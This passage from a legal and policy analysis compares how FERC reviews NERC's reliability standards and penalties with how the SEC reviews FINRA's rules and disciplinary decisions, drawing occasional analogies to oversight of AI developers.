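The statute's wording partly supports Moot's view. Congress would have had little reason to forbid FERC to defer on competition unless it expected some deference on engineering. But "due weight" could easily require less than approving every rational standard.

### The western reserve standard

In October 2010, FERC applied its reading to a standard that seemed to warrant strong deference. The standard, BAL-002-WECC-1, dealt with contingency reserve, the spare capacity operators use when a power plant or line suddenly fails. The proposal came from the Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC), which oversees reliability in an interconnection that covers 14 western states, two Canadian provinces and northern Baja California. Because WECC covers a whole interconnection, NERC had to presume that its proposal was sound, and FERC had to give due weight to the expertise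 of both WECC and NERC.

After using their reserves, operators have to restore them in case something else fails. The existing western standard gave them 60 minutes. The national standard allowed 90 minutes after the end of a 15-minute recovery period, or 105 minutes in all. WECC wanted to adopt the national period. NERC's board approved the proposal in October 2008, and NERC filed it in March 2009.

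FERC remanded the standard in *Version One Regional Reliability Standard for Resource and Demand Balancing* (2010). WECC had argued that it needed no further studies because the longer period it proposed for restoring reserves matched the one used elsewhere. After FERC said it was considering a remand, WECC supplied figures for the previous 15 years. With the longer period, another 139 second failures would have occurred before operators had to restore their reserves. Of these, 58 involved the loss of more than 500 megawatts of generation, and six involved more than 1,000.

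WECC considered losses below 1,000 megawatts too small to matter much, and it thought six larger losses in 15 years were too few to justify rejecting the standard. It also said the western grid would not normally become unstable without a third large failure.

FERC drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures. Six events in 15 years meant that every two to three years the West could face a disturbance capable of causing cascading outages. WECC had offered no historical figures or documents to support its claim about a third failure. FERC accepted that the longer period would not inevitably cause harm, but found that WECC had not justified the extra risk.

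FERC also had an engineering reason to doubt that the national restoration period suited the West. In most regions, heat limits how much power a line can carry, and because lines take time to heat up, operators can overload them briefly. Many western lines are limited instead by the voltage or frequency stability of the whole system, and exceeding that limit even briefly can start a cascade. Operators import power over these lines until they replace the lost generation, so a longer restoration period could prolong the strain on the lines.

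WECC's past statements weakened its case. Three years earlier, it had told FERC that its stricter regional standards were critical to reliability in the West. Some commenters argued that the longer period would fit better with the electronic system for scheduling power transfers. FERC replied that a WECC task force had called that system slow and cumbersome during emergencies.

FERC did not approve the standard, even after giving due weight to WECC's technical expertise, because its main objection was a lack of evidence. WECC had the expertise to study whether the western grid could safely go longer without full reserves, but it had not shown FERC such a study. An AI standards body that wanted to relax a safety threshold would have the same problem if it sent its supervising agency the new threshold without supporting test results.

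FERC's remand instructions set a stricter test than its reasoning did. FERC told WECC either to change the restoration period or to show that the longer one "would not increase the risk of a major disturbance". Read literally, the second option would be almost impossible, because more time without full reserves always adds some risk. Elsewhere in the order, FERC asked whether the level of risk was acceptable, which WECC could at least have tried to show.

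FERC was more accommodating on the amount of reserve. WECC's new formula would cut total reserves in the West by up to 650 megawatts, or about 9 percent. The original filing supported this with data from only eight hours, which FERC at first found inadequate. After further comments, FERC accepted the formula because it was still stricter than the national minimum, which would continue to apply. FERC also dropped its objection to a clause on counting ordinary customers' demand as reserve. It was satisfied that another standard would stop operators from cutting these customers off before the most severe level of emergency, though it asked WECC to make this clearer.

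Moot's test might have changed the result, because a reasonable engineer could think that a period used across most of the continent was good enough for the West, and that six large events in 15 years were tolerable. But *State Farm* also requires an explanation that fits the evidence, and WECC had not explained why a rule it had recently called critical was no longer needed.

The existing standard stayed in force after the remand. WECC later proposed a new version that kept the 60-minute limit, and FERC approved it in November 2013.

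### Approving a standard and ordering changes

Unlike the SEC, FERC cannot amend a rule itself. If FERC disapproves of any part of a standard, section 215(d)(4) requires it to send the standard back to NERC. But section 215(d)(5) lets FERC order NERC to submit a new or modified standard that addresses "a specific matter". FERC can therefore approve a flawed standard and order NERC to improve it, so the grid has a binding rule in the meantime.

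In Order No. 693, issued in March 2007, FERC reviewed 107 standards that NERC had proposed. It approved 83 of them and ordered changes to 56 of those 83, according to FERC's *Interpretation of Transmission Planning Reliability Standard* (2011). It left the other 24 pending until NERC supplied more information.

NERC had admitted that its standards needed significant improvement, and FERC gave way on several points. For example, it allowed a six-month transition during which companies would face fines only for the more serious violations. Neither NERC nor any major industry participant asked FERC to reconsider the order, according to Moot.

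Unlike FERC, the SEC did not regularly approve a rule while ordering changes to it. In 2006 and 2007, SROs sent the SEC 2,157 proposed rule changes. It rejected about 12 percent on procedural grounds but disapproved none on the merits. Counting formal rejections would also make FERC look lenient, because it usually approved a standard even when it wanted hundreds of changes to the set of standards.

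### How specific an order may be

FERC and NERC soon disagreed about how much FERC could demand under section 215(d)(5). An order to address tree contacts would leave NERC's engineers to work out a solution, but by ordering a minimum clearance of five meters, FERC would more or less write the standard itself.

NERC and the industry thought Congress had settled the question in 2002. Senator Tom Daschle had proposed giving FERC the power to set standards, while Senator Craig Thomas proposed giving it to an industry-run organization. Thomas argued that the work was highly technical and that Canada and Mexico would not want an American agency to write rules for a shared grid. The Senate chose his version, and nearly the same text became section 215 three years later.

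Moot also argues from the statute's structure that Congress would have had little reason to limit FERC to remanding a standard under one paragraph if FERC could rewrite it under the next. Congress had already given the SEC and the commodities regulator power to change private bodies' rules, so it knew how to write such a provision.

FERC agreed that it could not dictate the content of a standard. In Order No. 693, it said its orders should leave room for other solutions, and that NERC could propose an equally efficient and effective alternative that addressed FERC's underlying concern. But FERC also wanted to describe an acceptable outcome in some detail, so NERC would know what FERC was asking for.

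This compromise leaves FERC to judge whether an alternative is good enough. If FERC will accept only its own suggestion, it can keep remanding NERC's proposals until NERC adopts it. Moot thinks such standoffs would be rare if FERC deferred to NERC on technical questions. He recommends that FERC use its power mainly to set broad priorities and identify major flaws.

### The ballot that blocked an order

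The dispute became serious when the industry voted down a change that FERC had ordered. In Order No. 693, FERC told NERC to revise FAC-008-1, a standard on how much power each facility can safely carry. Owners of critical facilities would have to identify the component that limited each facility's capacity and calculate how much more power the facility could carry if that component were no longer the limit.

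Companies objected that this information mainly helped people who wanted to trade power. FERC answered that operators needed to know the weakest links in the system to run it safely. The companies neither asked FERC to reconsider nor went to court, so the order became final.

The drafting team included the requirement, and the draft won 70.01 percent of the weighted vote in November 2008. That would have been enough to pass, but some members had given reasons for voting no, so NERC had to hold a second ballot. In December the draft received 57.37 percent and failed. NERC started again in January 2009 without the requirement, and its board approved that version in May 2010.

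FERC had already responded on March 18, 2010, with nine reliability orders. In one, it told NERC to change its voting process so that members could not block a final FERC order. Section 215(f) lets FERC propose changes to NERC's procedural rules, though FERC cannot rewrite a reliability standard. In another order, FERC proposed to reject NERC's interpretation of a transmission-planning standard and substitute its own. Moot reports that Joseph Kelliher, a former FERC chairman, took the orders as a sign that FERC did not consider NERC a strong organization.

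NERC asked FERC to reconsider, pointing out that FERC had found only one blocked order among roughly 550, and that NERC had already dealt with about 175 of them. FERC replied that it had raised the problem of a minority veto when it certified NERC in 2006, and that it did not have to wait for more examples.

NERC also argued that the power to fine companies for violations should not serve a commercial goal. FERC answered that a requirement could help the market and still improve reliability. The industry had some reason to be suspicious of FERC's motives, because FERC's reliability powers cover many publicly owned transmission systems that its main market powers do not reach. Moot suggests this could tempt FERC to pursue market goals through reliability standards.

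Two transmission companies in Georgia went further and said that Order No. 693 required NERC only to consider what FERC asked for. They quoted a sentence in which FERC directed no outcome "other than that [the Commission's] comments receive consideration". FERC pointed out that the companies had added the words in brackets. The original sentence referred to suggestions from outside commenters, not to FERC's own orders.

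FERC's stronger argument came from the statute, which let FERC order NERC to submit a standard and decide when such an order was appropriate. That power would mean little if NERC could refuse. NERC could contest a proposed order in its comments, ask for rehearing and then sue, but it could not reject a final order by ballot.

FERC has the stronger argument, at least on whether NERC must submit something. The case is harder when an order looks sensible at first but engineers find that it was a mistake once they begin drafting, after the time to appeal has passed. FERC said NERC should then propose a safer alternative, but that does not help if the engineers conclude that no new standard is needed. Kelliher thought NERC had a duty not to file a standard it believed failed the statutory test.

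### The board gets a way around the ballot

NERC proposed a compromise in December 2010, and FERC approved it in March 2011. The compromise, a new Section 321 of NERC's Rules of Procedure, lets NERC's board act when the usual process has not produced a standard that responds to a FERC order.

The board can call a technical conference and put the draft to another vote within 45 days. In that vote, votes against the draft without written reasons count toward the quorum but not the result. The draft passes if it gets two-thirds support. If it gets at least 60 percent, the board can still approve it after taking further comments, if it finds the draft technically sound, practical and worth its cost, among other things.

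The board can also adopt a standard without a ballot. It can tell the Standards Committee to write one, or have NERC's staff write it if the committee fails to, and then adopt the text after 45 days of public comment. The draft that received 57.37 percent in 2008 would have failed even under the lower threshold, so the power to skip the ballot matters more when opposition is strong.

Oddly, Section 321 lets the board send the draft to FERC even if the board cannot support it, with a recommendation that FERC not approve it. The National Rural Electric Cooperative Association objected that section 215 allows NERC to file only standards that it "proposes to be made effective". FERC replied that this phrase applies to NERC's own proposals, not to standards that FERC has ordered.

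FERC can therefore approve a standard that both the industry and NERC's board oppose. But NERC's rules at the time did not let NERC submit such a standard to the Canadian authorities, so the same grid could have had different rules on each side of the border. FERC must also give due weight to NERC's technical expertise, which would presumably count against approval too, since NERC would be advising against the standard.

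The trade associations had already challenged FERC's 2010 orders in the D.C. Circuit, but their case was on hold while FERC considered the new rules. They supported NERC's compromise, and the court did not then settle the meaning of "a specific matter." If the court decided that question now, it could not defer to FERC's reading, because the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies on unclear statutes in 2024. NERC eventually adopted the disputed requirement on limiting components, and FERC approved it in November 2011.

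### Inverters and cold weather

NERC did not use Section 321 for more than thirteen years. In August 2024 it announced, in *Board Invokes Special Standards Authority for First Time*, that it would use the section for a standard on inverters, the electronic equipment that connects solar farms, batteries and many wind turbines to the grid. When a fault disturbs the grid's voltage, some inverters disconnect or briefly stop supplying power. If many do this at once, the grid can lose a large amount of generation.

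In Order No. 901, issued in October 2023, FERC gave NERC until November 4, 2024, to submit standards for keeping these resources connected through such disturbances. The draft then failed several ballots, according to NERC, and the board doubted that the usual process would meet the deadline. The board sent the draft to a technical conference and a new ballot, and the draft passed. NERC also issued a memo, *Summary of Issues and Alternatives Considered, Proposed Reliability Standard PRC-029-1* (2024), the kind of document Moot had asked for in 2010.

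NERC's standard let existing plants apply for an exemption if they would have to replace hardware to comply. FERC (2025) proposed that NERC file two reports on how many owners had asked for exemptions and why, rather than proposing to remand the standard. The reports would help FERC judge whether the exemptions weakened the standard. FERC (2025) approved the standard in July.

NERC's standard EOP-012 covers how generators prepare for freezing temperatures, which disabled power plants during severe storms in 2021 and 2022. FERC approved the second version in June 2024 but gave NERC until March 27, 2025 to clarify parts of it. NERC reported that the revised draft received 44.54 percent approval in its latest ballot, only two points more than in the previous one.

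This time the board used its stronger power. NERC (2025) explained in January that the Standards Committee would prepare a new text, the public would have 45 days to comment, and the board would decide in March. FERC approved the resulting standard in September 2025. NERC will also keep checking how plants perform in the cold. The American Public Power Association reports that NERC's board, in response to a FERC order, authorized a request for data from generators, which will be used in an annual filing.

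In 2024, the industry twice rejected a third standard, on planning transmission for extreme heat and cold, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Order 896* page. A later draft passed, and FERC approved it in February 2025.

### How long it takes

FERC's deadlines and Section 321 have shortened the process, but it is still slow. The table lists four standards that began with a FERC order and shows how long each took to become enforceable.

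| Standard | FERC's order | FERC's approval | First requirements apply | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility ratings (FAC-008-3) | March 2007 | November 2011 | January 2013 | 5 years 9 months |
| Extreme-weather planning (TPL-008-1) | June 2023 | February 2025 | April 2026 | 2 years 9 months |
| Inverters (PRC-029-1) | October 2023 | July 2025 | October 2026 | Almost 3 years |
| Cold weather (EOP-012-3) | June 2024 | September 2025 | October 2025 | 1 year 3 months |

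The cold-weather standard was quickest partly because NERC was revising an existing text and its board bypassed the ballot. The other two recent standards took nearly three years, and some of their requirements apply even later. Much of that time came after NERC finished drafting. FERC took almost nine months to approve the inverter standard, and owners then had more than a year to prepare. Developers of frontier AI can release several generations of models in that time.

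NERC's board set up a task force in 2025 to modernize the standards process and asked it for recommendations by early 2026. The law gives NERC considerable room to change the process. NERC has argued that section 215 requires the kind of industry consensus that the American National Standards Institute recognizes when accrediting a standards process. FERC rejected that argument in 2010 and noted that even the institute does not require a two-thirds vote. NERC could therefore lower the voting threshold or give its staff a larger role in drafting, as long as it kept public notice and comment, due process, openness and a balance of interests. FERC would have to approve the change, and the companies that now hold the veto could comment on it.

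## How disciplinary decisions and penalties are reviewed

FINRA and NERC also enforce their rules against particular people and companies, who can ask the supervising agency to overturn the decision. The agency's review is mostly about the past. It considers what the person or company did, whether a rule forbade it, and whether the punishment is too severe. The SEC is freer to disagree with FINRA on these questions than on a proposed rule. FERC has similar freedom with NERC's penalties but seldom uses it.

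### From hearing panel to court

A FINRA disciplinary case starts when its enforcement staff file a complaint, which must bring specific charges and give the accused a chance to answer them. A panel of three, normally a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry, hears the evidence and issues a written decision. If the panel finds a violation, it consults FINRA's Sanction Guidelines, which suggest penalty ranges for common offenses. The panel can also order restitution to customers.

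Either side can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council (NAC), a FINRA committee of industry and non-industry members. According to FINRA's *Adjudications & Decisions*, the NAC checks whether the panel's findings were legally correct, had factual support and followed the guidelines. It can also take up a case that nobody appealed. FINRA does not enforce the sanction during the appeal. The NAC's decision is final within FINRA unless the board of governors chooses to review it.

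FINRA then has to notify the SEC of the sanction, and the broker has 30 days after receiving that notice to ask for review. The SEC can also open a review itself. A broker who loses at the SEC can appeal to a federal appeals court, but FINRA cannot appeal when the SEC overturns its decision. The D.C. Circuit held in *NASD v. SEC* (2005) that FINRA's predecessor could not sue to restore a sanction, much as a trial judge cannot appeal when a higher court reverses the judgment.

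### What the SEC has to find about a violation

Under Section 19(e) of the Exchange Act, the SEC can uphold a FINRA sanction only if it finds that the person did what FINRA says they did, that this violated the provisions FINRA cited, and that those provisions, and the way FINRA applied them, are consistent with the Act's purposes. If the SEC cannot make all three findings, it must set the sanction aside, and it may also send the case back to FINRA.

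The second finding must rest on the rules FINRA named, so if FINRA punished a broker for breaking one rule and the evidence fits only another, the SEC cannot uphold the decision under the other rule. The third finding lets brokers object to how FINRA applied a rule, for example if it punished someone under a surprising new reading of vague language.

The SEC decides all this de novo. It reads the record itself and asks whether the evidence makes a violation more likely than not.

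In *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), the Supreme Court accepted the more-likely-than-not standard of proof for the SEC's own disciplinary cases. The brokers in *Gonchar v. Securities and Exchange Commission* later argued that NASD should have met a higher standard and proved fraud by clear and convincing evidence, but they lost.

The SEC normally decides from FINRA's record and the parties' arguments, as the Act allows, rather than holding a new trial. The commissioners can judge an email or an account statement as well as the panel could, but they do not see the witnesses testify. They therefore give considerable weight to the panel's view of who was telling the truth, and depart from it only when the record contains substantial evidence against it.

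Suppose a broker says he told his manager about an outside investment, and the manager denies it. If there is no document to show who is right and the hearing panel believed the manager, the broker will probably lose at the SEC too. The SEC defers to the panel mainly because the panel watched both of them testify, rather than because it knows the securities business.

### A broker's undisclosed hedge fund

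The D.C. Circuit is now considering an SEC order from a fairly ordinary FINRA case. William Kielczewski was a broker at Huntington Investment Company and was also involved in a hedge fund that Huntington did not offer to its customers. FINRA requires brokers to give their firm written notice before taking part in an outside securities sale, and to get its approval if they expect to be paid. Otherwise the firm cannot supervise the sale.

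Huntington fired Kielczewski on April 26, 2017. According to FINRA (2021), the firm reported that he had misrepresented his outside activity and taken part in private securities transactions without approval, though it knew of no customer complaints. The report led FINRA to investigate, and its staff brought charges in May 2019. In the complaint, staff accused him of making false statements to Huntington from January 2014 onward and promoting the hedge fund without disclosing his role, according to FINRA's *Order Denying Respondent William Kielczewski's Request* (2019).

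In FINRA's *Department of Enforcement v. William Joseph Kielczewski* (May 2020), the hearing panel suspended him from the industry for 18 months, fined him $50,000 and ordered him to pass a qualification exam before returning. It also found that he had willfully caused Huntington to file a misleading registration form (Form U4) and four misleading amendments. BrokeAndBroker's *FINRA NAC Affirms OHO But Eliminates Heightened Supervision* (2021) reports that the NAC affirmed the decision that year but removed a requirement of heightened supervision.

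A finding that a person acted willfully can have more serious consequences than a suspension. Under the Exchange Act, someone who willfully makes a false or misleading statement on a registration form is disqualified from the industry unless FINRA allows a firm to employ them. The SEC does not treat this disqualification as a sanction it can reduce, because the statute imposes it.

When FINRA refuses to let a firm employ a disqualified person, the SEC applies a slightly different test under section 19(f). It checks whether FINRA's stated grounds exist in fact, whether the refusal followed FINRA's rules, and whether those rules and their application fit the Act's purposes. The SEC can also order FINRA to admit the person if the refusal burdens competition unnecessarily. In one case, the SEC dismissed a firm's challenge after FINRA refused to let it keep its disqualified chief executive (*In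 the Matter of the Application of Meyers Associates, L.P*, 2017).

Kielczewski's appeal to the SEC was partly about evidence. A FINRA hearing officer had denied his request for FINRA to seek more documents, and Kielczewski told the SEC that Huntington had been free to choose which records FINRA saw. One charge depended on whether he had given written notice, so he argued that even a single document could have changed the outcome. This is a weakness in de novo review, because the SEC can reach its own conclusions about everything in the record but still miss evidence that was never included.

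The SEC upheld FINRA's decision against Kielczewski in late 2025. To do so under section 19(e), it had to find that he had done what FINRA described and that his conduct broke the rules FINRA cited. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), in a brief supporting Kielczewski, quotes the SEC's third finding, that "FINRA applied [its] rules consistently with the Exchange Act's purposes."

The brief also criticizes the order's treatment of due process. The SEC has long held that FINRA, as a private body, owes brokers the fair procedures required by the Exchange Act, but not all the constitutional protections a government agency would owe them. The foundation mainly argues that the Constitution allows only properly appointed government officers to do FINRA's work. A court that accepted this argument could void the SEC's order even if Kielczewski did everything FINRA says he did.

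### Whether the sanction is too harsh

The SEC applies a separate test to the penalty. It considers whether, given the public interest and the protection of investors, the sanction is "excessive or oppressive" or burdens competition more than the Act's purposes justify. This test leaves FINRA some discretion. A commissioner who would have suspended a broker for six months can still uphold a nine-month suspension, because it may be stricter than necessary without being excessive.

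If the sanction fails the test, the SEC can cancel it, reduce it or require FINRA to give back what it has taken, but the SEC cannot increase it. A broker therefore does not risk a heavier sanction by appealing to the SEC, whereas the NAC can raise a penalty as well as lower it. If the SEC thinks FINRA was too lenient, it has to bring its own case.

The SEC sometimes rejects a private regulator's findings or changes its sanctions. SEC's *In the Matter of the Application of Robert R. Tweed* (2023) reviewed FINRA's findings that the applicant had negligently misstated and omitted facts when he offered interests in a fund he controlled. The SEC upheld only some of the findings and set aside the sanctions. In SEC's *In the Matter of the Application of Thomas J. Lykos, Jr* (2025), which concerned outside help on a qualification exam, the SEC again rejected some of the findings and reduced the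 sanctions itself. Brokers can therefore win on review, but these two cases don't show how often they do.

A court of appeals reviews the SEC's decision more narrowly. It accepts the SEC's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them and reviews the sanction for abuse of discretion, so a broker needs more than a close case to win. The court in *Gonchar* said it would overturn a sanction only if it was "unwarranted in law [or] without justification in fact", though it could also reduce one that was excessive or did not serve its purpose. The SEC must also explain its decision, and in *Saad v. SEC* the D.C. Circuit sent the case back twice because the explanation was incomplete.

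John Saad was a regional director at a brokerage in Atlanta. In 2006, after a business trip to Memphis was cancelled, he checked into an Atlanta hotel and claimed expenses for the trip anyway. He also claimed the cost of a cellphone he had bought for someone else. FINRA barred him from the industry for life, and the SEC upheld the bar. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit sent the case back because the SEC had not addressed two possible reasons for leniency: his employer had fired him before FINRA became involved, and he had been under severe stress at work and at home.

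The court called a permanent bar "the securities industry equivalent of capital punishment", a phrase from an earlier case, and expected the SEC to consider mitigating factors with particular care before approving one. It did not say that Saad's bar was too harsh. FINRA and the SEC then considered the mitigating factors and kept the bar. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit accepted their treatment of those factors but sent the case back again for the SEC to consider whether *Kokesh v. SEC* affected the bar. The Supreme Court had just ruled in *Kokesh* that one of the remedies the SEC seeks in court was a penalty.

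The question mattered because courts expect FINRA's sanctions to protect investors, not simply to punish. The SEC said *Kokesh* made no difference because the bar protected investors from someone who had shown he was dishonest with money. The D.C. Circuit agreed in 2020. Saad had won twice in court over seven years, but the bar never changed.

A duty to explain can therefore improve a decision's reasoning without changing its result. FINRA also barred Louis Ottimo again after a remand on sanctions, and the SEC upheld the new bar (*In the Matter of the Application of Louis Ottimo*, 2022). Remands can still be useful. FINRA knows that the SEC will read its reasons, so it may choose a milder sanction in some cases because it could not defend a harsh one.

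### Waiting for the SEC

Under the Act, an appeal to the SEC does not suspend a sanction unless the SEC orders a stay, and the SEC must have a fast procedure for deciding whether to grant one. FINRA's own rules delay fines and suspensions until the SEC decides the appeal, but bars and expulsions, the most severe sanctions, apply during the appeal unless the SEC grants a stay.

Frank Black spent more than four years in this position. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina's *Memorandum and Order* (2026) recounts that FINRA charged Black and his firm, Southeast Investments, in September 2015. A panel barred him for life and imposed $243,000 in fines. The NAC kept the bar but cut the fines to $146,000. Half of that amount was for allegedly giving false testimony and fabricating documents, and half was for failures of supervision and email retention. Black appealed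 to the SEC in May 2019.

The SEC decided the appeal on December 7, 2023, five weeks after Black sued it and FINRA in federal court. It upheld the supervision and email findings and the $73,500 fine for them, but set aside the bar and sent the charges about false evidence back to FINRA. FINRA had produced some notes and a memorandum late, and the SEC did not think the delay was harmless. The SEC also wanted FINRA to consider Black's claim that evidence had been lost or destroyed. FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions August 2025* (2025) records that the NAC dismissed the remanded charges.

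Black had therefore been under a lifetime bar for four and a half years on charges that FINRA eventually dropped. In January 2025, the Fourth Circuit dismissed his petition challenging the remaining findings because the partial remand meant that the SEC's decision was not yet final. The SEC's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss and Reissuing Previous Opinion and Order* (2026) reissued the 2023 decision so that the court could review it. By March 2026, more than ten years after FINRA brought the case, the court had not ruled on the merits.

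Congress set no deadline for these appeals. The SEC's guidelines ordinarily call for a decision within eight months after the parties finish their briefs, or ten in complex cases, but the SEC can give itself more time. The SEC's *Administrative Proceeding File No. 3-20636* lists nine orders extending the time to decide Kielczewski's appeal. One of them, *Order Extending Time to Issue Decision* (2025), adds 90 days and gives no reason except that the SEC considered the extension appropriate "in its discretion". Delay probably hurt Kielczewski less than it hurt Black, because FINRA's rules put Kielczewski's suspension and fine on hold.

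Other appeals have taken even longer. The SEC took ten years to decide the brokerage Lek Securities' appeal from New York Stock Exchange sanctions, according to *NCLA to D.C. Circuit* (New Civil Liberties Alliance, 2026), a press release about the group's brief for Lek. The group wants the D.C. Circuit to throw out the sanctions because of the delay. *DC Circ. Doubts SEC Delay Harmed Lek Securities* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the judges seemed unmoved at oral argument in October and suggested that the old written record might still support the exchange's findings.

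The D.C. Circuit has been more willing to intervene before a firm loses its business. The Volokh Conspiracy's *DC Circuit Finds Some FINRA Authority Violates Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2024) quotes the court's ruling that FINRA could not expel Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the merits or the time to seek review had run out. The ruling was a preliminary injunction that applied only to Alpine and rested on constitutional grounds. It is much more useful to Alpine than winning an appeal after expulsion, when its customers and staff would probably have left.

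### Penalties on the power grid

NERC's penalties go through fewer steps. Under section 215(e) of the Federal Power Act, NERC can penalize a company for violating a standard after giving it notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The regional entities usually negotiate any settlement, which NERC reviews before filing a notice of penalty with FERC.

The penalty can take effect on the 31st day after NERC files. Within the first 30 days, the company can ask FERC to review it, or FERC can open a review on its own initiative. If neither acts, the penalty stands without FERC finding that it was correct. A review does not delay the penalty unless FERC orders a stay.

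FERC can affirm, set aside, reinstate or modify a penalty, or remand it to NERC. The Exchange Act lets the SEC modify a penalty only by reducing it, but FERC's statute has no such limit. A penalty must bear a reasonable relation to the seriousness of the violation and take account of the company's efforts to fix the violation promptly. Congress told FERC to give "due weight" to NERC's expertise when reviewing standards, but not when reviewing penalties.

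FERC has reviewed very few penalties. NERC filed its first 37 notices in June 2008, and FERC let all of them stand without further review. It has done the same with nearly all later notices, including those for large penalties. In January 2019, NERC filed a $10 million settlement over 127 violations of its security standards by a company it did not publicly name, and the settlement took effect without FERC review.

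Most companies settle and agree to their penalties, so they have no reason to ask FERC for relief. But a company and a regional entity that both want to close a case could agree on too small a fine, and the people who might lose power in an outage are not part of the negotiation. Their main protection is FERC's power to open its own review.

FERC used that power in the case of the Turlock Irrigation District, a public utility in California. A tree had come too close to a power line, and the resulting disturbance cut off electricity to customers. Turlock had agreed to a modest fine, and FERC reviewed whether it reflected the seriousness of the outage. In 2011 FERC left the fine in place but told NERC and the regions to give more weight to such outages in future cases.

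The Southwestern Power Administration, a federal agency that sells electricity from government dams, contested a $19,500 fine that a regional entity had imposed for breaking security standards. It argued that a federal agency could not be made to pay a fine to a private regulator without clear permission from Congress. FERC upheld the fine in 2012, reasoning that section 215 allowed penalties against federal agencies because Congress had made them subject to the standards. In *Southwestern Power Administration v. FERC* (2014), the D.C. Circuit overturned FERC's decision, holding that Congress had not clearly allowed monetary penalties against federal agencies, even though they must comply with the standards.

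The amount of money was trivial, but the case removed a class of grid operators from NERC's power to fine. We can learn little from it about deference on technical matters, because the court was deciding a legal question about government immunity, on which NERC's engineers had no special expertise. Turlock was mostly about the size of a fine. FERC has rarely had to decide what to do when a company and NERC's engineers disagree about whether something is dangerous.

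### Less paperwork for low-risk violations

The notice procedure was poorly suited to minor violations. For example, a utility might review its list of people with access to a control room two weeks late, find no mistakes, and change its calendar to prevent another late review. A full investigation and notice of penalty could burden everyone more than the violation did.

In September 2011 NERC proposed a simpler process called Find, Fix, Track and Report, and FERC accepted it with conditions in March 2012. A company that has fixed a low-risk problem can have it recorded without a penalty. NERC sends FERC a short spreadsheet entry on the problem instead of a full case file, and FERC has 60 days to look into it before the matter closes.

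NERC went further with "compliance exceptions," which FERC approved in 2015. These let regional staff handle minimal-risk problems outside the formal enforcement process, as long as the company fixes them. Companies still report these problems, which stay on record but carry no penalties. NERC now handles most noncompliance this way. FERC and NERC staff check samples of closed cases to see whether the regional entities judged the risk correctly and the companies fixed the problems.

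This is a sensible use of limited staff, and companies are probably more willing to report their own mistakes when they do not expect a fine. But it depends heavily on the first risk assessment being right. If regional staff wrongly rate a serious weakness as minimal, it may get no further review unless it is sampled. An AI standards body that let developers fix small problems informally would also depend on the accuracy of its first risk ratings.

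### Why technical rules get more deference

A reliability standard is partly a prediction about equipment and conditions across a whole region. FERC could study the western grid's record for months and still find several defensible limits on how long operators have to restore their reserves. Whether Kielczewski gave written notice, by contrast, is a factual question with one answer, even if the evidence is poor. Someone with no experience in securities can read the emails and listen to the witnesses, so the reviewer has less reason to defer to an expert body.

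American law has also long distinguished between decisions that single people out and rules that apply to everyone. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the Supreme Court held that a city had to give property owners a hearing before charging them for paving their street. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), it allowed Colorado to raise the valuation of all taxable property in Denver without individual hearings. People affected by a general rule can object together, and the companies subject to NERC's standards can vote on them. A broker facing a lifetime bar has no such group to object with, and both his accuser and his first judge work for FINRA or under its authority.

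The distinction is less clear when a violation depends on a technical judgment. In the earlier tree-trimming example, the regulator could prove a violation only by predicting how fast the branches would grow. FERC would have to decide how much to trust that prediction without the instruction on expertise that Congress gave it for reviewing standards, though it could still find the engineers persuasive. Similarly, a developer's risk determination often combines test results with a prediction about what people could do with the model.

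The formal standard of review also matters only if the agency opens a review. FERC examines every NERC reliability standard before it takes effect but almost never reopens a penalty. NERC therefore has more of the final say on penalties, even though FERC formally gives it less deference on them than on the content of a standard. This makes the last column of the table at least as important as the column on deference.

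| Review | Test | Deference | Remedy | Time limit | If the agency does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC on rules | Is the rule consistent with the Exchange Act? | None on the findings the Act assigns to the SEC, but it must approve a consistent rule even if it prefers another | Approve or disapprove; amend through separate rulemaking | 45 days, or up to 240 with extensions and formal proceedings | The rule takes effect |
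| SEC on discipline | Did the conduct occur, did it break the cited rules, and did FINRA apply them consistently with the Act? Is the sanction excessive, oppressive or an unnecessary burden on competition? | None on most facts; considerable weight on witness credibility; some room on sanctions | Affirm, set aside, reduce, cancel or remand; no increase | 30 days to apply; no statutory deadline for a decision | Without a review, the sanction stands; during an appeal, FINRA's bars and expulsions normally stay in force while fines and suspensions wait |
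| FERC on standards | Is the standard just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest? | "Due weight" on technical content; none on competition | Approve or remand; order NERC to submit a change | None | The standard does not take effect |
| FERC on penalties | Did a violation occur, and does the penalty bear a reasonable relation to its seriousness and reflect efforts to fix it? | No "due weight" requirement | Affirm, set aside, reinstate, modify or remand | 30 days to apply or open a review; no fixed statutory deadline for a decision | The penalty can take effect on the 31st day |

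## Where a regulated firm's own risk judgment is checked

The decisions reviewed so far have mostly been FINRA's or NERC's, but each regulator also has a rule that leaves a judgment about risk to the regulated firm and has someone else check it. These rules come closest to outside review of an AI developer's risk determination. The fuller example is CIP-014, NERC's critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standard on physical attacks. A company that owns high-voltage substations must identify those where an attack could destabilize the wider grid, and an outside party must verify its answer. FINRA's Rule 3110 lets each brokerage design its own system for supervising its staff, and FINRA checks whether the design was reasonable.

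### The attack at Metcalf

Early on April 16, 2013, attackers cut telephone cables near the Metcalf substation outside San Jose, California, and then fired rifles at the substation. They disabled 17 large transformers, which change electricity from one voltage to another. The utility PG&E, which owns the substation, avoided a blackout by rerouting power, but repairs took almost a month.

The attack drew little national attention until February 2014, when Jon Wellinghoff, a former FERC chairman, described it to reporters. According to the law firm Van Ness Feldman, four senators then asked whether the grid was adequately protected. FERC responded on March 7 with *Reliability Standards for Physical Security Measures* (2014), an order giving NERC 90 days to submit a standard. Akin Gump's *FERC Directs NERC to Propose Mandatory Reliability Standards Regarding Physical Security Risks* reports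 that one of the four commissioners, John Norris, warned against overreacting to Metcalf. He wanted cyberattacks, geomagnetic disturbances and natural disasters to receive as much effort as physical security.

FERC asked that owners identify their critical facilities, evaluate the threats to them, and carry out a security plan. It did not prescribe a method for identifying critical facilities or a minimum number of them, though it expected the number to be fairly small. NERC shortened its comment and voting periods and filed CIP-014 on May 23, about two weeks early. FERC approved it that November in *Physical Security Reliability Standard* (2014), better known as Order No. 802.

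### How an owner decides what is critical

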